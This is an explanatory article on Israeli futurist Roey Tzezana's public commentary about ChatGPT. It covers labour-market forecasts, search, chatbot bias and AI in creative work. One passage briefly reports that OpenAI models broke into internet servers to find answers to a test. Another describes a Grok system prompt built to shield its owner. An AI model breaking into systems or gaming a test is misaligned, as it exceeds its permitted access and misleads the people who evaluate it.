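# Roey Tzezana's public commentary on ChatGPT and generative AI in Israel

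## Who Roey Tzezana is and how he explained ChatGPT to Israelis

Roey Tzezana (רועי צזנה) is an Israeli futures researcher at Tel Aviv University. Futures studies uses trends, scenarios and expert judgment to explore possible futures, and people who practise it in public, as he does, are often called futurists. Since the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Tzezana has explained generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound, video or code on request) to Israeli newspaper readers, radio listeners and business audiences.

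According to Tel Aviv University's *Dr. Roey Tzezana*, a staff biography, Tzezana took a degree in biology and then a master's and a doctorate in nanotechnology at the Technion, Israel's institute of technology in Haifa. He has since researched new technologies and their effects on society with the European Union, the Israeli government and private companies. Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Roey Tzezana*, an older profile, adds the Israeli police to that list. When that profile was written, he was a fellow of Tel Aviv University's Yuval Ne'eman Workshop for Science, Technology and Security, and he directed courses about the future at the Hebrew University and the Technion.

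He has since been based at the university's Blavatnik centre for cyber research. Jio Institute's *Dr. Roey Tzezana*, a profile from an Indian university, lists two earlier posts outside academia. He was head of methodologies at SparkBeyond, a startup that applies AI to strategic analysis and forecasting, and a senior researcher at the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs competitions with very large prizes for solving technical problems. He worked on human longevity at XPRIZE, according to a promotional profile, *Roey Tzezana, Ph.D*. More recently he has worked on automated forecasting systems and used generative AI to simulate geopolitical scenarios, and he has co-founded an institute for AI safety.

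Tzezana was writing for the general public long before ChatGPT. His first book, *The Guide to the Future*, came out in late 2013, and *Rulers of the Future* followed. He is also the main writer and editor of a Hebrew blog, Mada Acher ("a different science").

### Language models, and what ChatGPT changed

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Technion's *Chatbot WS Summary* (2025), a Hebrew workshop handout, explains the process. Developers feed the system text from Wikipedia, websites, blogs and discussion groups. From this it learns how probable each word is, given the words before it. After "Shabbat", for example, "shalom" is highly probable. The system then writes new sentences by choosing likely words one after another. To improve the answers, developers train it again with examples of good replies, and people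 pick the better of several candidates. Gamus (2023), in *talking with a machine*, a science explainer from ChatGPT's first months, identifies the technique used in this second round as reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts itself to earn more approval. OpenAI had sold access to such models since 2020, mostly to programmers. With ChatGPT, it offered one on a free web page where anybody could type a question and get an answer.

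### The January 2023 interview

Tzezana's fullest account from that winter is a long interview, *senior managers are looking to see where ai can replace you* (2023), which the daily newspaper Israel Hayom published on 25 January, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. The newspaper introduced him as a specialist in the social effects of new technology who performs as a magician and mentalist in his spare time. Both he and the interviewer often say "GPT-3" when they mean ChatGPT. GPT-3, the model family behind the chatbot, was by then more than two years old.

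The interviewer began by asking whether the world had just seen an earthquake or a slight shift. Tzezana first explained why it could be seen as a slight shift. He said ChatGPT had arrived with a mass publicity campaign and was built on a language model that had been on the market for about two years, but the general public could now use it and see how impressive it was. He then turned to the earthquake, saying that people were now seeing things that two years earlier they "could only dream about".

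He dates the model about correctly, and he had a personal reason to stress its age. He told the paper that he had been corresponding with GPT-3 and similar systems for a year and a half, asking them to write future scenarios. He had used the model since the middle of 2021, so for him the news was public access. But he leaves out the second round of training. The original GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so it could easily respond to a question with more questions. OpenAI had since used human feedback to train a later version to answer questions, follow instructions and keep up a conversation. Much of what struck new users in December 2022 came from that training. His claim about a publicity campaign is also doubtful. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview" with a blog post, and most of the publicity came from users sharing their conversations.

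For Israeli readers, the most striking part of Tzezana's explanation was probably about Hebrew. He said ChatGPT's grasp of the language had taken everyone by surprise. Nobody had set out to teach it Hebrew, but "this sly fox" had found enough on the internet to understand it, though it still had a lot to learn. His main point holds, since ChatGPT worked in Hebrew without being designed for it, but the fox image is slightly misleading because the model did not go looking for anything. OpenAI had collected a huge amount of web text, about 93 percent of it English in GPT-3's case, and some of the rest was Hebrew. The training procedure is the same for every language, so the model learns which Hebrew words follow one another as it does for English, but less well because the sample is smaller.

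Tzezana said ChatGPT still talked "garbage" and that its information stopped at 2021. He used the same word when he discussed Google's fear of releasing an unreliable product of its own. He expected later versions to be more precise and more to the point, and to deal with current questions.

He did not say where the garbage comes from, but next-word prediction explains it. A model that picks likely words will produce a likely-sounding sentence whether or not its training text contained the relevant fact, and nothing in the basic procedure checks the result. The cut-off exists because the model learns from a fixed collection of text that ends on some date. Gamus, writing seven weeks later, explained more of this and advised readers to use such tools intelligently, know their limits and not rely on them for life-changing decisions. Tzezana gave readers a better sense of why ChatGPT mattered,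 though they would have had less idea of when to distrust it.

Tzezana explains AI through comparisons rather than by describing how it works, and some of his comparisons make an argument. Asked whether AI would put an end to human creativity, he said that he used it to write songs and that the results were not bad at all. Yet when he sent such a song to somebody, it fell flat, because the other person knew that no human effort or intention lay behind it. He added that anyone can beat the sprinter Usain Bolt by riding a motorbike, but people would still rather watch runners race each other. His comparison implies that AI songs may become as good as anyone's and still fail to move people who care about the effort behind them.

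This works for a race, where everybody can see the motorbike, but a reader or listener often can't tell how a work was made. Tzezana later wrote about one such case, the Japanese novelist Rie Kudan. She won a literary prize with a book in which, by her own estimate, about five percent of the text was sentences copied directly from ChatGPT.

### His guesses about GPT-4

In January 2023, rumours were circulating widely about GPT-4, the successor model, which OpenAI had not yet released. "Everybody is guessing," Tzezana said, and he passed on a list of rumours without claiming them as his own. OpenAI released GPT-4 seven weeks later, on 14 March, so the list is easy to check against the company's description of the model.

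- He was "pretty certain" that GPT-4 would work with longer texts and draw insights from them. It did. The largest version could take in about 25,000 words at once, against roughly 3,000 for the model behind ChatGPT. He also expected more parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, but OpenAI did not publish the count.
- One of the guesses, he said, was that GPT-4 would deal with pictures, video and music as well as text, give its opinion on Bach, and possibly make pictures, films and tunes of its own. At release this was mostly wrong. GPT-4 could interpret images, a feature that OpenAI held back from the public for another six months, and it produced only text.
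- It might be able to write a complete book in a requested style, perhaps not an amazing one but a good starting point. GPT-4 could not do this in one go, since even the 25,000-word limit covered the request and the reply together. A patient user could get a book out of it chapter by chapter.
- Its code would improve. On a standard set of short programming problems GPT-4 solved 67 percent, up from 48 percent for its predecessor.
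- It should read and write better in any language with plenty of text on the web. OpenAI gave GPT-4 a multiple-choice knowledge test in translation, and in 24 of 26 languages it beat the older model's score in English. Some of those languages, such as Welsh and Latvian, have far fewer speakers than English. Hebrew was not in the test.

His predictions about text, in which he was most confident, held up well, but his guesses about other media, which he had marked as speculation, were too early. OpenAI connected ChatGPT to an image generator in October 2023, and by April 2025 the Technion handout listed spoken conversation and the analysis of images and video among chatbots' ordinary abilities. The ability to compose tunes first appeared in separate services built for music.

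GPT-4 improved less on the two faults he had named. Its knowledge also ended in September 2021, so at release its information was no more current than that of the system he had described in January. OpenAI reported that the model made fewer factual errors but warned that it still made things up. Developers fixed the outdated knowledge by letting chatbots search the internet, another feature on the Technion's list, rather than by changing the model itself. Tzezana had not said when this improvement would come, so he was not wrong, but a reader in 2023 could easily have expected it in the next version.

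### Where Israelis have heard him

Tzezana gives newspaper interviews and also writes columns. Hayadan, an Israeli popular-science site with an English edition, publishes the columns under the spelling Tsezana. Its *Dr.Roey Tsezana archive* contains 25 of them, dated from 11 December 2022 to 25 April 2024. The first two appeared within two weeks of ChatGPT's release and are about image generators. One is about how these tools can help scientists, and the other is about a comic book credited only to the writer Steve Coulson and the image generator Midjourney.

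In April 2023, Hayadan published Tzezana's column *Even programmers are starting to fear that ChatGPT will replace them*. He based it on a WhatsApp message from a friend who manages sixty people at a large technology company and had been testing the chatbot on programming work. Unlike in the interview, Tzezana reports what the friend asked ChatGPT to do and what it produced, includes points where the friend contradicts him, and adds footnotes to research on the labour market.

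About a third of the 25 columns are about AI. The others cover subjects such as glowing petunias, an illegally cloned giant sheep, and a treatment that gave a deaf boy his hearing, so regular readers encountered chatbots as one invention among many. The AI columns continued into May 2024, when Hayadan's *futurology* page carried one about employers who use AI to interview applicants and monitor staff.

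He also speaks to live audiences. Hayadan's undated report *The fear is not about artificial intelligence* covers a talk he gave at the Bloomfield Science Museum in Jerusalem during its scientists' night. There is little evidence about his television appearances. In his own undated profile, Live Forever Club's *Roey Tzezana*, he writes that he has appeared frequently on TV and radio and has addressed hundreds of conference audiences.

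On 22 July 2026, he explained on the radio station 103FM how OpenAI models had broken into servers on the internet in search of answers to a test. Maariv's *הבינה המלאכותית ברחה מהמעבדה* ("The artificial intelligence escaped from the lab") reports that he compared the model to "a desperate student". A day later, the business daily Globes released a podcast with him. Hila Weissberg (2026), in *בחסות ה-AI הייטקיסטים יבינו שאין להם ברירה וילכו לצווארון הכחול*, presented it as the second episode of a series on whether people will still have work.

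Tzezana shared a stage with the trend researcher Adi Yoffe at the Globes business conference. Nevo Shafir (2026) reported their discussion of the labour market on 1 December in *הייטקיסט יהיה אינסטלטור?* ("Will the tech worker become a plumber?").

Tzezana's most specialised audience was the Silicon Club, a forum of chief executives from Israeli technology companies, which met on 12 October at the ANU museum in Tel Aviv to discuss the dangers of autonomous AI systems. Avi Blizovsky (2026) recounts in *כשהבינה המלאכותית לומדת לעקוף את הכללים* ("When artificial intelligence learns to get around the rules") that Tzezana opened with an example from archaeology. Thousands of years ago, hunters in the deserts of the Middle East built long, converging stone walls to trap animals. The walls were low at the start and aroused no suspicion, and by the time the animals found the way blocked, it was too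 late to turn back. Tzezana asked the executives to think of the rapid progress of AI in the same way.

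## What he predicts for jobs, and how the predictions have fared

In the January 2023 interview, Israel Hayom asked Tzezana whether managers would dismiss people whose work AI had made redundant. He said they would, and that this was already starting. His forecasts have since become gloomier. In 2023 he expected companies to hire fewer beginners, but by 2026 he expected many high-tech workers to leave for blue-collar jobs.

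### The ten-percent argument

Tzezana conceded in 2023 that it would be difficult to build a computer that does everything a programmer does until the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human ability across intellectual tasks. But he argued that companies could save money long before then. He thought AI could already take over ten percent of a programmer's tasks, which would free up a good deal of time. He said that automating ten percent of a profession's tasks is enough to set off a "shockwave".

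Tzezana expected AI to affect beginners' jobs first. Senior managers in several industries were quietly checking how many of their junior workers' tasks AI could do, and many found that it could do the work. A company that would have hired ten "rookie programmers" could then hire eight and use AI to make up the difference, without firing anyone. Tzezana thought it obvious that companies would do this.

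He also predicted that people who can apply the technology to their work will earn more, and that the rest will probably lose their jobs or see their pay frozen. He cited a recent MIT study that linked much of the historical inequality in wages to automation, but did not give its title or authors. It is almost certainly *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022) by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which MIT had publicised two months earlier. They estimate that automation explains 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the American wage structure between 1980 and 2016.

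That study supports him less than he suggests. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared groups of workers by characteristics such as education, age and sex. Wages fell behind in groups that had specialised in routine tasks in fast-automating industries, and most of the affected workers had no degree. Their wages suffered because machines took over their group's tasks, and the study does not show that individuals could avoid this by learning to use the machines. Tzezana's argument about programmers also depends on generative AI doing to routine coding what earlier machines did to routine factory and office work. That is plausible, but the study can't show it because its data end in 2016.

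### Working his numbers

Tzezana's two figures, ten percent of the tasks and eight hires instead of ten, don't match. If AI does ten percent of the work of ten programmers, there is still enough work for nine. To reduce that to eight, AI would have to do twenty percent. Perhaps he meant ten percent as an average for the whole profession and a larger share for beginners, whose tasks are simpler, but he didn't say so.

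Neither figure accounts for the time spent checking the AI's work. If AI does twenty percent of the tasks and the programmers spend a quarter of the saved time reviewing the results, the company saves only fifteen percent of their time and needs eight and a half people.

Even a ten percent reduction in staff can be a shockwave for beginners if companies achieve it by not replacing people who leave. The *High-Tech Employment Survey* (2026) from the Israel Innovation Authority, the government agency that supports the technology industry, puts voluntary resignations at 4.3 percent of staff in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a company that needs ten percent fewer people can get there in about fourteen months without dismissing anyone, as long as it hires nobody during that time.

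All of this assumes that customers want the same amount of software as before, but they may want more because AI makes it cheaper to produce. The table shows how many programmers a company needs for work that used to take ten.

| Share of tasks AI does | Demand unchanged | Demand up 11% | Demand up 25% | Demand up 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 11.3 | 13.5 |
| 20% | 8 | 8.9 | 10 | 12 |

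If AI does 20 percent of the tasks, demand has to grow by 25 percent to keep all ten people in work. If wages were the whole cost of software and companies passed the full saving on to customers, the price would fall by 20 percent, and customers would only have to keep spending the same total amount. But if wages make up half the price, it falls by only 10 percent, and customers have to buy 25 percent more in response to a smaller discount.

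Ziv Katzir, who runs the national AI programme at the Innovation Authority, expects this kind of growth. Karish-Hazony (2024), in *The man in charge of AI in Israel predicts professions will disappear*, quotes him as saying that some professions will disappear and others will appear, without mass unemployment. His example is the pathologist who looks for cancer cells under a microscope. AI could let a laboratory analyse ten or even a hundred times as many biopsies and pass only the unclear ones to a human expert. Pathologists are scarce, so he does not expect their number to fall.

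Katzir's example works because patients need far more biopsies than pathologists can examine. Israeli software companies were similarly short of workers in 2022, but the shortage has since eased. Even in Katzir's laboratory, the machine handles the easy cases, which beginners usually learn from. The number of experts could hold steady for years while it becomes harder to enter the profession, so Katzir could be right about unemployment and Tzezana about beginners.

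American hiring data give Katzir some support. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research found little evidence in 2026 that AI was reducing employment in the most exposed occupations. Employment in coding-heavy jobs was still growing, though more slowly than before, and online advertisements for software developers were increasing. But these totals can hide a shift from beginners to experienced workers, the part of the forecast that matters most here.

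### Beginners in the Israeli job market

Israel's tech industry had very few openings for beginners in 2025. Globes' *Jobs scarce for juniors in Israel's tech industry*, published that June, reports that the placement company Ethosia counted 5,641 vacancies, of which 88, or about 1.5 percent, were open to people without experience. Ethosia estimated that 1,800 people without experience were looking for work, about twenty for each vacancy open to them. For people with one to three years' experience, there were fewer than three job seekers per vacancy. Ethosia's chief executive, Eyal Solomon, said that large companies used to train newcomers and now use AI tools for part of what that training covered. He said that for these companies, hiring juniors had turned "from an investment to an expense".

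His explanation is almost exactly Tzezana's, but without a comparable figure for 2022, the count can't show how far openings for beginners have fallen. Globes' *Tech unemployment up, job vacancies down* covers an earlier study, which found that vacancies fell sharply in 2024, mainly for young and inexperienced workers. The researchers blamed both the war and AI.

Globes' *Tech jobs expanding, but it's tough for code writers* uses Israeli Employment Service figures to report that the industry as a whole was recovering by February 2026. Vacancies had risen from about 10,000 to about 14,000 over 2024 and 2025. Yet 16,308 tech workers were looking for jobs, up from 7,205 in January 2022, while national unemployment had fallen. The pay gap between high-tech and other jobs had also widened by about a fifth. Companies seem to be competing for experienced workers while beginners struggle to get hired.

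This fits Tzezana's prediction about junior workers better than his prediction about pay. So far, experience seems to count for more than skill with AI, since young graduates who used chatbots throughout their degrees should otherwise be in a strong position.

There are some signs that hiring of junior workers is recovering. In May 2026, CTech, an Israeli technology news site, reported that tech giants were hiring juniors again after years of cuts. In June, though, it reported figures from the investment firm SignalFire that showed junior workers still faring badly, while experienced engineers' jobs remained among the safest in the industry.

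### How much of this is AI

Israeli high-tech had many other problems in these years. The Israel Innovation Authority's *The Effect of AI on Employment in the High-Tech Industry* (2026) lists a worldwide slowdown in recruitment, a correction after the record hiring of 2021 and 2022, and the country's political and security situation. The US Federal Reserve also raised its interest rate from near zero in early 2022 to above five percent by mid-2023, and startups that depend on investors' money had less to spend on staff. Growth in Israeli high-tech employment had already slowed in 2023, too early for ChatGPT to have caused much of the slowdown.

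The war clearly affected the number of tech jobseekers. It came close to 20,000 in June 2025, during the military operation against Iran, and had dropped by several thousand by the following February, even though AI had improved in the meantime.

Some of the work has also moved abroad. The Israel Innovation Authority's *More than 400,000 Employees in Israeli High-Tech in 2025* shows that private Israeli companies have placed a growing share of their research and development staff in other countries since 2019, especially in Eastern Europe, where developers earn less, and in the United States. The number of research and development staff in Israel fell by about 3,500 in 2025, the first decline in a decade, while product roles, such as product manager and designer, grew by 15,000. AI tools that speed up coding could produce that pattern, since somebody still has to decide what to build, but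 the Authority considers it too early to tell.

The most careful attempt to isolate AI's effect on unemployment comes from the Taub Center, a research institute in Jerusalem. In *How Artificial Intelligence Changed the Composition of the Unemployed in Israel*, Debowy, Epstein and Weiss (2026) scored 46 occupations for exposure to AI and tracked unemployment in each through September 2025. In 2022, the exposed occupations had lower unemployment than the rest. From the second quarter of 2024, higher exposure was associated with higher unemployment. The authors attribute this change to AI, after controlling for vacancies, each occupation's unemployment in 2019 and economy-wide shocks.

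Programmers' unemployment rose by an average of 1.5 percentage points between 2022 and 2024–2025. By this method, AI caused 12 to 20 percent of the rise, or at most 0.3 points. About half or more of AI's share comes from a worse match between unemployed programmers and the vacancies on offer. The paper's example of such a mismatch is a shift in demand from junior to experienced programmers, although its data do not separate the two groups. Ynet's *AI drives rise in unemployment among programmers and sales workers* quotes Gil Epstein, a co-author of the paper, as saying "Juniors are the first to pay the price", but the article's age figures come from an American study, which found that employment fell by 13 percent among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations that AI threatens to replace.

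The estimate could be too high or too low. High interest rates hit software companies harder than schools or hospitals, and a control for economy-wide shocks doesn't capture that. Debowy and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without high-tech occupations and got similar results, which makes it less likely that they mistook a slump in technology for an effect of AI. But they calculated the programmers' share from the average relationship across all occupations, so the true share is larger if AI has affected programming more than its exposure score suggests.

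AI's influence on hiring has also grown since their data end. In the Innovation Authority's surveys of high-tech companies, about 3 percent reported reducing hiring because of AI in December 2025, and almost 10 percent did in June 2026. The surveyors asked about AI only after companies had described their hiring and layoff plans, so the question could not influence those answers. Managers may still prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales because it reflects better on them. About 7 percent of companies named AI as a reason for broad layoffs, up from 5 percent, while 28 percent named general efficiency measures.

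Tzezana was therefore right that AI would reduce hiring before it led to many dismissals, and probably right that beginners would suffer first. He was too early when he said in January 2023 that the shockwave was "already happening", since the Taub Center's estimates show no clear effect until more than a year later. He also made the choice between ten programmers and eight sound obvious, but three and a half years later, nine in ten of the surveyed companies did not report having made it.

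### The move to blue-collar work

In 2023 Tzezana advised people to use the technology rather than fight it. He went much further in the Globes podcast of 23 July 2026, hosted by Weissberg, where he predicted that many high-tech workers would realise they had "no choice" and go into blue-collar work. He repeated the forecast at the Globes business conference, as Shafir reported on 1 December.

The podcast also covered which layer of workers AI will hurt most, but Globes' summary does not identify it. Tzezana also suggested that people may come to prefer robots to humans, but the summary does not explain this suggestion.

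Some evidence supports the direction of the move. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Israel's Labor Market* (2026), Ece Ozge Emeksiz, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, compares what AI can do with the tasks in Israeli occupations. She estimates that about 23 percent of workers are in jobs where AI is more likely to replace than to help them, including computing specialists and salespeople. Manual work and personal care are among the least exposed. The Employment Service also warned in February that unemployed software workers may have to change profession, though it added that AI tools might instead increase the number of people working in programming. The idea was already popular in Israel. CTech's *From quantum computing to the 'revenge of the blue collar'* listed skilled trades among the job trends for 2026.

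But Emeksiz measures which jobs AI could affect, and none of these studies counts programmers who have become plumbers. The employment figures make a large move into the trades unlikely so far. Israeli high-tech had about 424,000 employees in the first quarter of 2026, roughly seven percent more than before. If all 16,308 tech jobseekers had gone into the trades, they would have equaled less than four percent of that number. Most would also have strong reasons to keep looking for tech work, which probably pays much more. A high-tech employee produces about 827,000 shekels' worth of output a year, compared with 283,000 for a construction employee.

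The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has warned that even blue-collar trades such as plumbing are protected only for a time (Fortune, 2025). If people do come to prefer robots for some kinds of service, as Tzezana's remark suggests they might, a former programmer who retrains for that work could lose a job to automation a second time.

Adi Yoffe, who shared the stage with him at the conference, proposed to "take the 100% job and cut it into pieces". If she means shorter hours, her idea would address the problem in his 2023 example. Ten programmers working 80 percent of a full week do as much as eight full-time ones, so the company could hire two beginners it would otherwise turn away. The other eight would earn less if pay fell with hours, and otherwise the employer would pay more for the same work. Companies that already regard juniors as an expense are unlikely to adopt such an arrangement voluntarily.

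The forecast also depends on software jobs changing first and the trades much later, and experts have been wrong about the order before. Moshe Vardi, an Israeli computer scientist at Rice University, has studied AI's effect on work for many years. He told Blizovsky in October 2026 that he had expected drivers to be among the first to lose their jobs and mathematicians among the last. Driverless cars have spread more slowly than he expected, and doctoral students in mathematical fields are already asking him what place they will have.

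By his own account, Tzezana has a better record on this point. He told Israel Hayom that he had warned "over a decade ago" that AI would threaten white-collar workers. People who act on the blue-collar forecast would risk years of retraining on a prediction about the order of the next changes, which Vardi no longer tries to predict. He advises the students to be flexible and respond quickly.

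## What he said about search, media, misinformation and education

In December 2022 the New York Times reported that Google had declared an internal emergency over ChatGPT. A month later Israel Hayom asked Tzezana whether the company had reason to worry, and he said yes.

### Answers instead of links

He reasoned that people want answers and search only because they have to. ChatGPT gives them the answer, whereas Google gave them a list of sites that might contain it. If Google did the same, its users would not need to search, so they would see fewer adverts and Google would earn less. He thought Google already had more sophisticated AI than ChatGPT but had seen no good reason to "shoot itself in the foot". It also feared for its credibility if its system produced nonsense.

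The fear about credibility came true almost at once. In February 2023 an advert for Google's new chatbot, Bard, showed it making a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. In May 2024 Google began putting AI-written summaries above its search results in the United States, and one of them suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. Google later extended the summaries to most of the world.

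The fear about advertising has not come true so far. Google's revenue from search rose from about $162 billion in 2022 to more than $220 billion in 2025. Tzezana treats answers and adverts as rivals, but most of the money comes from people searching for something to buy, such as a flight or an insurance policy. Questions such as how high a mountain is were never worth much to advertisers. Google has also been selling adverts in and around the summaries since 2024.

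The sites that used to get the clicks have done worse. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults. When a results page had an AI summary, they clicked an ordinary link in 8 percent of visits, compared with 15 percent when it had none. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. Some of the gap between 8 and 15 percent may come from the kind of search, since Google shows summaries more often for full questions, which may need fewer clicks.

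News publishers have seen a similar drop. In January 2026 the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism published figures from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by about a third between November 2024 and November 2025. The comparison probably exaggerates the fall, because an American presidential election took place in November 2024. Still, Tzezana was right about what people want from a search engine. He expected this to hurt Google, and he did not mention publishers in the interview.

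He also agreed with the interviewer's description of ChatGPT as Microsoft's "golden opportunity", because Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and could build the technology into its products. StatCounter estimates that the worldwide share of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, rose only from about 3 percent to about 4 percent over the next two years.

### Whose agent is it?

A search engine that gives one answer has more influence over its users than one that gives ten links, so it matters whose interests the answer serves. Tzezana called this the agent dilemma. An agent, such as a lawyer or an estate agent, acts for somebody else, and the usual worry is that agents look after themselves. Companies build and fund AI to make money, so Tzezana expected them to implant an "intended bias" in it, even though AI seems to be the perfect agent because it has no will of its own. He thought unintended bias,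 which a system picks up from records of the past, could be worse.

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has since provided examples of both. In February 2025 users found that its system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot, included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's engineering chief, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. When Fortune (2025) asked Grok about Musk, it still replied that he "amplifies disinformation".

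In July 2025 the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked the new version of Grok, Grok 4, about Israel and the Palestinians. According to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025), 54 of the 64 citations in its answer referred to Musk's views. The programmer Simon Willison repeated the test, asking for a one-word answer, and saw Grok search for Musk's posts about Israel, Gaza and Hamas. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Grok also did this when asked about abortion and immigration, but not when asked about the best type of mango.

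Grok's published instructions did not direct it to consult Musk. Willison's best guess was that the model had information about who made it and who owned the company, so it searched for the owner's opinion when a user asked for the model's. xAI soon gave much the same explanation and changed the instructions.

If that is right, the bias was unintended but still served the owner, and Tzezana's two categories don't allow for that combination. But it supports his suspicion that unintended bias is the more serious kind. Anyone who obtains a chatbot's instructions can spot an order to protect Musk, but people discovered this behaviour only by testing the answers.

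Tzezana analysed one of the Grok 4 cases himself for Hayadan, whose headline called the chatbot an engine that spreads Musk's opinions "under the guise of 'searching for the truth'". The headline implies that the disguise was deliberate. The evidence for that is weak, although xAI advertised Grok as truth-seeking and released it without catching the problem.

### Predicting who will reoffend

In 2023, Tzezana illustrated unintended bias with an AI system that advises a judge on how likely Black and white Americans are to reoffend. He said the system would rate Black Americans as much more likely to do so. "You can call this racism," he said, but he attributed the result to patterns in the historical data. But he also said that using AI this way preserves social gaps, and he wanted society to ask instead how the same knowledge could help people rehabilitate themselves.

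He assumes that the historical data show who committed crimes, but the data actually record whom the police arrested and the courts convicted, which also depends on where the police looked. The American Civil Liberties Union found in 2020 that Black Americans were 3.6 times as likely as white Americans to be arrested for possessing marijuana, although both groups used it at similar rates.

In a made-up example, two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 former prisoners, 300 of whom commit another offence. The police patrol the first neighbourhood heavily and catch 60 percent of its reoffenders, but only 30 percent in the second. The records now contain 180 reoffenders from the first and 90 from the second, so a system trained on them will rate people from the first as twice as risky. Its developers might test it against the following year's arrests and find it accurate, because the same patrols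 produced those arrests too.

The objection is weaker for killings, which seldom go unrecorded, than for drug offences. It still matters for Tzezana's proposal. Help with rehabilitation is a sensible response if one group really does reoffend more, but it would not close a gap caused by the patrols.

American courts had argued about a real system of this kind years before the interview. COMPAS, a commercial risk score, does not use race as an input. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of the Black defendants as higher risk, against 23 percent of the white ones. The company replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both findings can be true. Researchers have since proved that when recorded reoffending rates differ,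 an imperfect score can't be equally reliable for both groups and also make each kind of mistake at the same rate in both. People would still have to choose between these ideas of fairness even if they had more data.

Tzezana also said that AI "almost determines" how long people spend in prison. This overstated AI's role in sentencing in the United States, where Wisconsin's supreme court ruled in 2016 that judges could consider a COMPAS risk score but could not let it determine the sentence.

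### Phones that watch, and pictures nobody believes

Tzezana was more worried about governments than about companies. He said that dictators always fear an uprising, and that with AI the Stasi or the KGB could have got into everybody's smartphone and monitored conversations for anti-government content. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 staff and even more informers to watch 16 million people. A person had to listen to each tapped call and read each opened letter, a limit that software removes.

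His second example was a photograph taken somewhere the government wants to keep out of the news. The AI on the phone would restrict sharing so that hardly anybody saw the picture. He said something similar was already happening in certain countries but did not name them.

The closest real examples come from China. In 2019 researchers at Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto, showed that the Chinese messaging app WeChat was deleting politically sensitive images from private chats before they arrived. WeChat did this on its own servers, not on the phone. In November 2022 Apple limited AirDrop, which sends files directly between nearby phones, on iPhones sold in China, after protesters had used it to share leaflets. That restriction was in the phone itself, but it was a simple time limit that needed no AI. Tzezana had combined two real forms of censorship into one more advanced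 than either.

He warned that democracies that let their governments use AI this way would soon become completely monitored societies. If the state decides which values an AI system follows, he said, it needs "extremely tight supervision – governmental, public, and legal". He did not explain how the three would work together, and governmental supervision is awkward because the state would be supervising itself. Israelis had recently seen the importance of legal supervision. In March 2020 the government let the Shin Bet security service track the phones of coronavirus patients, and the Supreme Court insisted on legislation and later restricted the practice.

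No dated statement by Tzezana about deepfakes or fake news in general has turned up, apart from his remarks on biased and unreliable chatbots. His example of the blocked photograph assumes that people would believe the picture if they saw it, which is now less certain. Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) recounts how Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, had to show that he was alive and that his image was not AI-generated after rumours of his death spread in March 2026. A government that wants to suppress a real photograph may now only need to call it a fake. In the autumn of 2025, Citizen Lab also described a campaign with Israeli backing that urged Iranians to revolt, partly through videos made with AI. Both cases involve AI that makes pictures, whereas Tzezana had warned about AI that suppresses them.

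### Songs, novels and effort

In 2023 Tzezana thought his AI-written songs fell flat because people missed the human effort. A year later he seemed to value that effort much less. In *The writer who received an award for writing with artificial intelligence*, a Hayadan column about Rie Kudan's prize-winning novel, he mocks the complaint that machine-made work has no feeling. He writes that monks who copied books, portrait painters and hand-drawing animators all asked "Where's the feeling?", and that people enjoy printed books, photographs and computer-animated films no less than their ancestors enjoyed the handmade versions.

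The monks are a poor comparison because the printing press replaced only the people who copied books, while a language model can do some of the author's work. The camera is a closer comparison, since it took over part of the work portrait painters were paid for.

His best evidence comes from Jennifer Lepp, a novelist who has to publish a book every nine weeks to make a living. She gave an AI system a summary of each scene, edited its output, and produced 23.1 percent more words. Her readers didn't notice, and the AI had written some of the sentences they marked as especially good. This is consistent with his argument about songs, since Lepp's readers did not know AI had helped. Hayadan later covered an experiment by the fantasy author Mark Lawrence in which readers who did not know who had written each story preferred those by OpenAI's GPT-5.

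Tzezana also argues against the idea that writing is magic. The poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge held that great poems come from a spontaneous imagination. Tzezana contrasts him with Edgar Allan Poe, who in 1846 published a step-by-step account of composing "The Raven". Tzezana expects an advanced AI to follow the same steps within a few years and write poems that rival Poe's. Critics have long suspected that Poe invented the procedure after writing the poem. The procedure also starts with choosing the effect the poem should have on its reader, which is the human intention that people found missing from Tzezana's songs.

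In the column, Tzezana thought that AI could not yet write a good book in February 2024. It could write episodes or short stories at best, and a human would have to edit them or throw them out. One of his success stories is the science fiction writer Tim Boucher, who made 97 "books" in nine months, but at 2,000 to 5,000 words each, their combined length is less than that of *War and Peace*.

Tzezana expected Hollywood's screenwriters to lose eventually. Their 2023 strike won a three-year agreement that barred studios from forcing them to use AI or secretly giving them AI-written scripts, but let writers choose to use it. He admired the compromise but said it obviously wouldn't last. He cited estimates that AI would write complete, high-quality scripts by 2027, and said that if it didn't, it would one, two or five years later, which makes the forecast hard to prove wrong before the 2030s.

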